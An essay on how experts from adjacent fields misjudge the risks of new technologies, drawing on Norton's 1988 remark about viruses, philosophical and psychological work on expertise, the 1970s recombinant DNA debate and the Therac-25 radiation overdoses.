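# When experts from neighbouring engineering fields misjudge the risks of a new technology

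## What adjacent expertise is and when trained intuition can be trusted

According to *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, by the British anti-virus developer Alan Solomon, Peter Norton told an interviewer in 1988 that computer viruses were an urban legend, like the crocodiles in New York's sewers. Norton was an American programmer known for his utility software for the IBM PC. The software company Symantec bought his business in 1990 and launched Norton AntiVirus that December.

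Norton knew the PC thoroughly and had written a book on its inner workings. He had adjacent expertise, which is real skill in a field that shares tools or subject matter with a new technology but not the technology's main way of failing. Someone who writes disk utilities knows how a machine stores and loses files, but the danger of a virus comes mostly from its copying between machines and from the people who write and spread such programs. Adjacent experts are often the only technical people available to ask about a new technology, and they can misjudge its risks in two ways. A dismissal is a confident judgement that a risk is absent or negligible, and an overstatement is a confident judgement that puts a risk well above what the evidence, then or later, supported. Both have occurred repeatedly since molecular biologists began to argue over recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, and there is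 now the same kind of dispute about artificial intelligence.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Much of what a skilled person knows is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that come from practice and that the person cannot fully put into rules. The idea goes back to the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes nurses in a newborn intensive-care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but researchers identified the signs they were using by going through particular incidents with them. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse with twenty successful years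 on an adult ward could therefore read a sign in a newborn the wrong way round. The nurse would find the mistake hard to notice, because tacit knowledge is not written down as rules that state which patients they apply to.

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add something to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with people who contribute to it. Collins acquired interactional expertise himself by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. By the end of the 1990s he was arguing technical points with them, although he was not a physicist.

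Collins and Evans (2015) propose in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle match a practitioner in any test made up purely of language. They call this a bold conjecture and say it may be wrong. They looked for its limit in conversation tests with blind people and were surprised not to find it. But this fluency takes long immersion among people who do the work, which few adjacent experts have had by the time a journalist asks for their view. Collins and Evans also suspect that the fluency decays once the contact stops.

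An adjacent expert may thus lack both kinds of expertise in the new field but have plenty of the contributory kind in a neighbouring one, which is still of some use. In the 2002 paper, Collins and Evans use the term "referred expertise" to describe what the manager of a large scientific project has. Such a manager has no hands-on skill in most of the specialisms involved but knows first-hand what such skill is like in a related science. The Physics World reviewer of their later book gave the idea more weight than they had. The reviewer argued that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist with perfect command of the field's language, because the physicist brings mathematics, instrumentation and practice in handling data. This is persuasive for refereeing, which draws on skills that the two branches of physics share, but much weaker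 for forecasting how an unfamiliar technology will go wrong, which may depend on expertise that the neighbouring fields don't share.

Adjacent experts may also sound surer than specialists. Collins and Evans observe that scientists just outside a specialism tend to become certain about its results first. Specialists keep hearing each other's counter-arguments, while their neighbours get condensed accounts of the dispute from journals, colleagues and the press. Outsiders also tend to want a yes or a no because they have something to decide. This generalisation comes from case studies of scientific controversies and has no error rate, but it does mean that a listener who ranks speakers by confidence may get the order wrong.

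### Ballantyne on trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives the standard account of what is wrong with judging outside one's field. Epistemic trespassers are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who insisted that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical trials failed to find these effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

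Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. An expert in that field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. This definition doesn't depend on job titles or on being right, so Newton counts as an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken. Ballantyne doesn't object to looking into another field's questions, only to answering them confidently.

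He thinks trespassing is common because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so an expert in only one of these lacks some of the evidence or skills needed. Questions about the danger of a new technology are nearly always hybridized. A device's engineers can judge whether it can fail, but how often people will misuse it, how far the harm will spread and whether anyone will notice in time are questions for other fields. An engineer who answers the whole question is therefore trespassing on most of it, possibly while discussing only engineering.

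Ballantyne argues that when an expert realises that a question is hybridized and that she lacks the other field's evidence or skills, she learns that she formed her opinion without material that a reliable answer requires. That is a reason to lower her confidence, unless she has one of three defences. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, but establishing this usually takes a good deal of knowledge of that field. She might say that her own evidence settles the matter, though it is then odd that the debate goes on. Or she might say that her skills carry over.

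Ballantyne expects this last defence to be among the most common, and he spends the most time on it. In a classic experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target, which refraction made appear out of place. Some of the boys had first learned how refraction works, and they adjusted in fewer shots than the rest when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their knowledge carried over because the new task had the same underlying structure as the old one. Ballantyne notes that it might not have helped if the experimenters had swapped the water for a liquid with different properties. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. In one study, researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and roughly three quarters gave a number. One boy who added the animals to get 36 explained that this was the kind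 of thing you do in such problems.

People often disagree about whether a new technology has the same underlying structure as the expert's own field. The easiest way for the expert to find out would be to look at their record of past judgements in the new field, but a newcomer has no such record.

Ballantyne draws on a finding by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning to explain why trespassers don't notice that they are trespassing. People who know little about a subject also tend to be poor at recognising how little they know, because judging well takes the same knowledge as telling good judgement from bad. A trespasser may know just enough about the other field to feel confident in it. Ballantyne offers experts two ways to stay honest without retraining. They can make a conditional claim, such as "if the epidemiologists are right about this, then that follows", and leave the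 condition to the epidemiologists. Or they can work with someone from the other field who will test their answer, which Ballantyne compares to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land. He suspects that most important questions can't be answered without some trespassing, so he doesn't want to abolish it.

### Who draws the boundaries

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson replies that crossing a boundary is warranted more often than Ballantyne allows, and that much of it isn't trespassing. Fields overlap, and some sit wholly inside others. In Watson's central case, a blood specialist in charge of a patient's care turns down a cancer specialist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant. She claims no special skill in oncology, but she knows that a transplant requires good nutrition and that this patient cannot absorb enough food. She is also considering the whole patient, while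 the consultant is considering only the cancer. On Watson's account, her authority extends only as far as the two fields overlap. Similarly, a hospital lawyer can speak about the definition of brain death, which the lawyer helped to write into policy, but should not comment on ventilator settings.

This seems right, and it improves on a simple rule that experts should stay in their lane, because the test is whether the overlap between the fields covers the point at issue, not whether the speaker has left their own field. But it supports adjacent experts less than it may appear to. By definition, their field shares a great deal with the new one but not its main way of failing, so they are well placed to make many of their claims but poorly placed to draw the conclusion people most want from them. They can do both in one interview, in the same tone of voice. Watson also grants that consulting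 a range of neighbouring experts helps little when the problem is new, as in the first months of Covid-19, when specialists did not yet know how the virus behaved.

The economics writer Noah Smith is more suspicious and asks who draws the boundaries. Accusing someone of trespassing can be a way to avoid answering them. In the disputes that Collins and Evans discuss, arguments about the facts regularly include arguments about who counts as a legitimate commentator. Their best-known example, taken from the work of Brian Wynne, concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. A boundary based on certificates excluded the farmers, who had no scientific qualifications, even though they knew things the government scientists didn't. They knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and they had decades of experience of grazing animals near the Windscale-Sellafield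 nuclear plant. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

Ballantyne's definition withstands this objection better than the everyday use of his phrase, because he defines expertise by evidence and skill, and the farmers had both. But someone still has to decide which evidence is relevant, and with a new technology people disagree about that. Neither the technology's builders nor its critics are neutral on the question. The builders tend to say that the relevant knowledge is how to build it, while the critics often say it is how the technology affects people.

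### When intuition deserves trust

Ballantyne asks whether an expert is entitled to an opinion. Kahneman and Klein ask a more practical question: when is an expert's immediate sense of a situation likely to be accurate? Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who make good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. They can do this because a workable course of action comes to mind at once, and they imagine carrying it out before acting. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

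Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back stored information that contains the answer. They draw two conditions for trusting intuition from this definition. The environment must be regular enough to supply valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that shows quickly and clearly whether a judgement was right.

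A burning building very probably gives off signs before it collapses, and a commander who attends many fires can learn them. The future price of a single share has no comparable signs, because the current price would already reflect any reliable public one. So a commander's unease about a floor deserves more weight than a trader's hunch about a stock, however experienced the trader. Skill can still develop where chance plays a large part, as in poker, where good players reliably find the better bets. But some environments teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations could spread the disease and make his hunches come true.

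Both conditions apply to tasks rather than to people, so a professional can have excellent intuition for one part of a job and none for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe that it is the rule. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may do much less well at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Both parts of the job feel alike to the professional, because confidence depends largely on how coherent the available information is, and scant information can be very coherent. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. His feeling of insight persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless.

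Someone who has spent twenty years fixing database software works in a highly regular environment, where the same input produces the same fault and clear feedback arrives in minutes. Their hunches about databases deserve a lot of trust. Now suppose a reporter asks them whether some new kind of program will do serious harm across thousands of organisations in the next ten years. The vocabulary and the machines are the same, but the answer depends on what users, attackers and other programs will do, the outcome will take years to show, and nobody has yet seen enough cases to learn from. The engineer still sees daily proof of their competence at work, but none of it bears on the reporter's question. Kahneman describes financial professionals in much the same position, who get ample feedback on their short-term work but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgements.

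The old cues can fail in several ways. They may reverse, as they did between adults and newborns. Experts may also face a situation for which they have learned no cues. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the structural supports has suffered unexpected damage, which no amount of ordinary firefighting prepares anyone for. The early record may also mislead. If a disaster requires a rare combination of circumstances, several years without one will feel like confirmation to the person who dismissed the risk, although a dangerous technology could easily have produced the same record.

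However, Kahneman and Klein also list engineers, with weather forecasters and logistics specialists, among the professionals who typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. They credit standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. They base this on the experts Klein had studied and give no count, but it is plausible. A structural engineer asked about a chemical process, for example, can refer the question to a chemical engineer. This habit depends on engineers recognising that a question is outside their field and on there being a specialist to refer it to. Both conditions can fail when a new technology is built from familiar parts, because the question seems to belong to the engineer's own field and specialists in the technology don't exist yet.

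Even a technology's pioneers therefore lack trained intuition about its failures if no one has had repeated practice with them. The pioneers still have more of the relevant evidence than experts from neighbouring fields, which matters. Ballantyne's examples mostly involve an established field whose experts could correct the outsider, as doctors corrected Pauling. In a field that is two years old, there may be no one who can do this.

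The Kahneman and Klein conditions apply to intuition. Experts can also offer explicit arguments and calculations, whose steps other people can check wherever the expert was trained. This matters even when experts work in their own field. In a study that Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran in 1969, experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose poor sample sizes when they went by feel, although they knew the rules. The resulting advice was to calculate the sample size instead. An adjacent expert who explains a mechanism, says which facts it depends on and names the ones she hasn't checked gives her listeners an argument they can assess, even if her intuition is worthless.

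### Judging a past judgement

Hindsight makes every wrong prediction look foolish, so it helps to put the same questions to each case:

- Who made the judgement?
- What experience did it draw on?
- What exactly did they predict?
- What could they have known at the time?
- What happened?
- Did precautions change the outcome?

Norton's case shows why each of these takes some work. Our source for the remark is Solomon, who sold anti-virus software and had an obvious interest in the story. The remark is also vague, and a retelling can easily turn a claim that viruses will never trouble an ordinary office into a claim that they don't exist. As for what was knowable, *Computer Systems Under Siege* (McLellan, 1988), published in the New York Times on 31 January that year, reported infections at companies and universities in the United States and five other countries. Unless Norton gave the interview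 in the first weeks of January, a flat denial that viruses existed contradicted that report.

Assessments of an expert's judgement should separate what could be known at the time from what happened. An expert can weigh the available evidence properly and still be wrong, like Newton, and someone judging outside their field can be right by luck, so anyone who looks only at outcomes will learn to admire people who were lucky.

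Precautions make it hardest to judge from outcomes whether a warning was right. If experts warn of a disaster, people spend heavily to prevent it, and no disaster comes, the record looks the same as if the experts had overstated the danger. A heeded warning can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, whereas the typhoid doctor's predictions caused the outcome that confirmed them. The best check is usually a comparison with places that faced the same danger and did less about it, where such places exist.

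Even careful answers to all six questions don't correct for how the cases were chosen, and famous errors are a badly biased sample because an expert who correctly calls something harmless attracts little attention. Suppose, for illustration, that adjacent experts make 1,000 confident judgements, of which 50 turn out badly wrong. If half of the bad judgements and one in a hundred of the good ones become famous, people will remember 25 errors and about 10 successes. Roughly seven in ten of the remembered judgements will be wrong, compared with one in twenty of all those made. Researchers add to this bias. Kahneman and Klein concede that psychologists in Kahneman's tradition generally find errors more interesting and instructive than correct performance. The literature on trespassing also reuses a few favourite examples. Ballantyne notes that Tom Nichols had also used Pauling as an example in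 a book on expertise. Famous cases are good evidence of how a skilled person comes to misjudge a neighbouring technology, but estimating how often this happens requires studies that collect judgements before the outcomes are known.

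## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1979: molecular biologists judge an epidemic risk

Whereas Norton dismissed a danger that turned out to be real, the molecular biologists who first learned to join genes from different species warned in the early 1970s that their own experiments might spread disease. Specialists in infectious disease later persuaded most of them that they had overrated the danger.

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Researchers cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut at particular sequences. One of these, EcoRI, leaves short "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut will pair up, and a second enzyme seals the join. If one piece is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other, the researcher can put the joined ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies.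 The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used the K-12 strain, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s.

### Berg's experiment and the call for a pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to attach SV40 genes to a plasmid and copy them in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan in June 1971 on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying its genes could spread them from person to person. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to colleagues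 he decided not to put the genes into *E. coli*.

Some reassuring evidence about SV40 already existed, because manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some lots contained the virus. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a meeting in January 1973 at which virologists reviewed what they knew about several million recipients and found no sign of a change in cancer rates. But less than twenty years had passed since the first vaccinations, and nobody had studied the virus's genes inside a bacterium. After that meeting Berg tested his own laboratory staff. According to Yi, all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus was clearly getting from the dishes into people, though none had fallen ill.

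By 1973 EcoRI had made joining genes easy. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used it to combine two antibiotic-resistance plasmids and grow the result in *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes their reason, which was that the properties of the new DNA "cannot be completely predicted in advance".

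### What the scientists at Asilomar knew

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They knew how to cut, join and copy genes. But Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, writes that many molecular biologists had received only "rudimentary instruction" in handling dangerous microbes or in microbial ecology. In the field's early laboratories, people sucked up virus cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes and spun *E. coli* in centrifuges that gave off a mist of bacteria.

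Ephraim Anderson of Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service was one of the few exceptions, as he had dealt with epidemics of gut infection. When a panel presented its proposals on plasmids, Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they all probably had too little experience. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Anderson and another British bacteriologist, H. Williams Smith, also presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel's long report contained calculations on the same point, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them.

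The relevant knowledge had reached Asilomar, but few people there were equipped to evaluate it. Their training probably led them to focus on the wrong part of the problem. Molecular biologists learn what a gene does by moving it into a cell and watching, so they would naturally ask what a tumour gene might do inside a gut bacterium. They could more easily forget to ask whether the bacterium would still be in the gut a week later. The dispute did not divide strictly by field, though. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with SV40 hybrids, wrote a minority report asking for stricter conditions than the rest of the virus panel wanted.

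Participants at the meeting voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner won support for "biological containment", the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

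The NIH published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set out four levels of laboratory, from rooms for work with harmless organisms to facilities with airlocks and protective clothing, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

### Why K-12 was unlikely to start an epidemic

In June 1977 specialists in gut infections and epidemiology met geneticists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine the risk from K-12. The specialists knew what a bacterium must do to make people ill and to spread, so the meeting could break the feared epidemic down into separate steps.

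Bacteria carrying foreign DNA would first have to get into someone, most likely a laboratory worker who swallowed them. The antibodies in Berg's laboratory suggest that this was plausible. The bacteria would then have to survive in the gut. K-12 survives poorly there because it has lost parts of the outer coat that protect wild strains, during some fifty years of laboratory culture, and because it must compete with better-adapted resident bacteria. Anderson and Smith fed K-12 to human volunteers and looked for live bacteria in their faeces. The strain did not establish itself and disappeared within days, they reported in *Nature* in June 1975.

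The foreign DNA might still persist if K-12 passed its plasmid to a resident strain before dying out. Anderson also looked for this in his feeding study and found that the risk was low. Many of the plasmids used for cloning also lack the genes needed to transfer themselves.

Next, the bacterium carrying the plasmid would have to become able to cause disease. This usually takes a combination of traits, such as sticking to the gut wall, producing a toxin and resisting the body's defences. One added fragment of DNA is unlikely to supply them all. Researchers had given K-12 known virulence genes from other bacteria, and it still did not behave like a natural pathogen.

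Finally, the disease would have to spread. An epidemic grows only above the epidemic threshold, when each infection causes more than one other on average. Gut bacteria spread mainly through faeces, food and water, so sewers and clean water help keep that average down.

The probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that four steps remain after someone swallows the bacteria (survival, transfer, disease and spread) and that each has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then one swallowing in a trillion would start an epidemic. The real argument is weaker than this arithmetic because the steps aren't independent. A worker taking an antibiotic has fewer resident bacteria to compete with K-12, and if the plasmid carries resistance to that drug, the drug will also favour any resident strain that picks the plasmid up. In an extreme test of the competition problem, researchers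 gave rats and mice with no gut bacteria χ1776, a weakened K-12 strain developed by the American microbiologist Roy Curtiss. It still failed to colonise them.

The specialists at Falmouth concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. They came much closer than the gene-splicers to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, because they had seen many gut bacteria succeed or fail in people and usually learned the result within days. They also offered reasons and experiments that geneticists could check. In 1974 Curtiss had sent out a 16-page memorandum urging restrictions that were in some respects tighter than the Berg letter's. According to the National Library of Medicine, he too came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless. By about 1978 some signers of the Berg letter were calling their earlier fears exaggerated.

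### The polyoma experiments

Pollack's worry about tumour viruses needed a separate test, because viral genes might harm the person who swallowed them even if the bacteria never spread. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, ran one with polyoma, a virus of mice. Polyoma is highly contagious among mice but does not infect people (Huerkamp 1999, *Polyoma Virus*). The researchers could therefore look for harm in animals that were easy to infect, without endangering themselves.

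The team first needed a baseline for viral DNA without its protein coat. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan, Rowe, Martin and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. Between 0.1 and 1 nanogram of injected DNA caused infection. Mice fed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

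In the main experiments, the team spliced the polyoma genome into a plasmid or a virus that infects bacteria, and grew the product in K-12. They then fed the material to mice or injected it into them. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome on a plasmid did not infect the mice. A likely reason is that splicing breaks open the ring of viral DNA, and a mouse cell would have to cut out the viral DNA and close the ring again before the virus could multiply. A cell could recover a complete genome more easily from two copies joined end to end, and some injected material with two copies did infect mice, though much less efficiently than polyoma virus itself.

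The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, ran its own version in cultured mouse cells. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) report in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that none of the recombinants was as infective as polyoma DNA and most were significantly less infective.

In *Nature* in December 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued that Rowe and Martin's results were less reassuring than supporters claimed. Their argument had some merit, since some of the recombinants did infect mice. But laboratories were already growing whole tumour viruses, so the useful comparison for safety rules was with that work. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, later defended cloning in a recollection published by EMBO, arguing that working with tubes of whole virus was the most dangerous way to study viral genes because viruses have evolved to infect. A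 joint US and European workshop at Ascot, England, had reached a similar view in January 1978, concluding that cloned viral DNA posed no greater risk than the infectious virus or its nucleic acid.

The NIH eased its rules in two stages. In December 1978 it released revised guidelines that lowered the containment requirements for K-12 and followed most of the Ascot recommendations. It also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The polyoma papers appeared in 1979, and that September the NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt a wide range of K-12 experiments from the guidelines.

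### Was the alarm an overstatement?

The 1974 letter was too tentative to count as an overstatement. Its signatories said that they couldn't predict what the new DNA would do and asked for time to find out. Pollack's warning of a disaster also depended on one of the viruses turning out to cause cancer in people. The charge of overstatement fits the detailed hazard classes better. At Asilomar, one working group put all experiments with random fragments of animal DNA in its highest class, although nobody had measured the hazard. Those who feared that K-12 would cause an epidemic greatly overestimated the risk, and some of the evidence against that fear was available by February 1975.

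The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. Precautions are unlikely to explain this, because the authorities removed most of them while the research expanded. The record is therefore good evidence that the risk of an accident was small, although it is weak evidence about the risk of deliberate misuse.

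The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, defends the caution in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger fault was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear process for revising them. His defence is convincing for the original seven-month pause, but less so for the restrictions on tumour-virus genes. The Scientist reports that the ban on cloning them lasted until 1979, and Mertz never cloned the DNA she had made in 1972.

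The other part of the defence is that the dispute prompted researchers to collect the missing evidence. But the rules also hindered that research. In the same memoir, Fredrickson writes that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". EMBO outlined its polyoma experiment in February 1976 and discussed the results four years later, after a long approval process. A short pause with funding and permission for risk experiments would have been easier to defend than several years of general restrictions.

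In *Molecular Politics*, the historian of science Susan Wright argues that the reassurance rested on a narrow question, whether one enfeebled strain could become an epidemic pathogen. A negative answer doesn't establish that a laboratory worker is safe from a toxin made by bacteria in the gut, or that the same genes would be harmless in another species. Even the strains designed for safety were less predictable than expected. *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776* (Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson, 1978) found that the strain's sensitivity to bile, one of its safety features, varied. The microbiologist Stuart Levy found that disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted.

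The people offering reassurance also had an interest in the answer. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO wanted its risk experiments partly to help reduce restrictions. They also show that in February 1976, before EMBO had any results, its committee called the proposed US rules the upper limit of what was necessary. The organisers of the Ascot workshop did not officially invite Britain's advisory group, whose members included representatives of laboratory staff.

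Wright's objection is a fair criticism of how far people stretched the Falmouth conclusion, but the evidence against a K-12 epidemic was still strong by 1977. The polyoma experiments tested a different risk, whether viral genes could infect the animal that received them, but they also used K-12. Most of the reassurance about other host organisms came later, from years of use without a disaster.

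## Computer-controlled machines, 1983 to 1996: hardware safety methods applied to software

The specialists at Falmouth broke an epidemic into steps and asked how likely each one was. Engineers who build dangerous machines make a similar calculation, using records of how often each part fails. In the 1980s, manufacturers began to use software for jobs that switches and mechanical stops had done, and some of them kept making the same calculation, treating a program as one more part. This method had worked well on earlier machines, but it usually led them to dismiss the risks of software.

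### How engineers estimate the failure of physical parts

Physical parts fail mainly because they wear out or because of random events, such as a resistor burning through. Engineers can predict both kinds of failure fairly well from past records, such as how many of the last ten thousand relays stuck in a year. Designers make mistakes too, but Nancy Leveson (2017) explains in *The Therac-25* that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used the machine. Only random wear-out remained, so they could treat a reliable machine as a safe one.

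Engineers have two standard methods for working out how failures of parts affect the whole machine. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they take each part in turn and ask what the machine would do if it failed. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work backwards to its causes. For example, a boiler bursts if the thermostat sticks and the relief valve jams, and the thermostat sticks if a contact welds shut or a sensor breaks. If either cause is enough, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If both are needed, the engineer multiplies the probabilities, provided that the two failures are independent. Each branch ends at a failure whose rate the engineer can look up or measure.

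Engineers duplicate critical components because the probability that two independent components both fail is the product of their individual probabilities. If a machine has two shut-off channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same use once in a million uses. Adding the second channel therefore makes a complete shut-off failure a thousand times less likely.

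The calculation is wrong when the failures aren't independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason, such as a flood, a bad batch of components or a technician who miscalibrates both channels. If each channel fails with probability *p* per use, and a fraction *b* of its failures have a shared cause, both fail with a probability of about *bp* + (1 − *b*)²*p*². With *p* at 0.001 and *b* at 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. Shared causes then account for more than 99 per cent of the joint failures, and the channels fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third channel barely helps if the shared cause disables it too.

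Good hardware engineers already knew the idea that would have helped most with software, that a single cause can make redundant parts fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They add that designers of critical hardware look systematically for common failure modes and change the design to remove them.

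### Why a software design error behaves differently

A program doesn't wear out, but a design error makes it fail every time certain conditions occur, and only then. Every copy contains the same error, so two copies that receive the same input will fail together. In the formula above, *b* is then 1 and the second channel adds no protection. If one copy fails once in 1,000 uses, the pair also fails once in 1,000 uses.

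A failure rate such as "once in 1,000 uses" is also hard to interpret for a program. The error is always there, and how often it causes trouble depends on how often the triggering conditions arise. That frequency can change when an operator learns to type faster or someone moves the program to a different machine. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weaker evidence for a program than for a relay, unless future use will closely resemble past use.

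Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't show that software meets the very low failure rates required for life-critical use, because the testing would take too long. If a program fails on average once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run it for about 114,000 years to expect a single failure.

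### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that fires a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors, made the machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits, regulators' files and other documents. They could not obtain details of how AECL developed and managed the software, so they inferred most of them from letters and testimony.

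The machine could treat a patient with the electrons themselves or convert them into X-rays, which reach deeper tissue. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current, because the filter that evens out the X-rays absorbs so much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

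Makers of radiation therapy machines traditionally used interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam from coming on unless everything is in place. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had its own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and it could work without its computer, which was only a convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware safety devices. One programmer had written the software over several years, building on code for an earlier model. Leveson and Turner could find no information about the programmer's training.

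In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety using a fault tree. According to the final report, the analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They also assumed that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying, and that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The tree did include computer failures. Without giving a justification, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion.

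The assumption about wear is true, but it is reassuring only to someone who thinks failures happen to a sound design after it leaves the factory. AECL's analysts quantified the failures their method could handle and left out design errors in the program that controlled the beam.

AECL installed eleven of the machines, and the first ones ran from 1983 without apparent incident. Then six patients received massive overdoses in under two years. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

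| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Blamed a small position switch and redesigned the way the computer read it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury |
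| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Said that an overdose was not possible and suggested an electrical fault |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Confirmed a software error after the hospital's physicist had reproduced it |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Found a different software error and described the repair as simple |

Three of the six died of complications from the overdose, one of whom already had terminal cancer.

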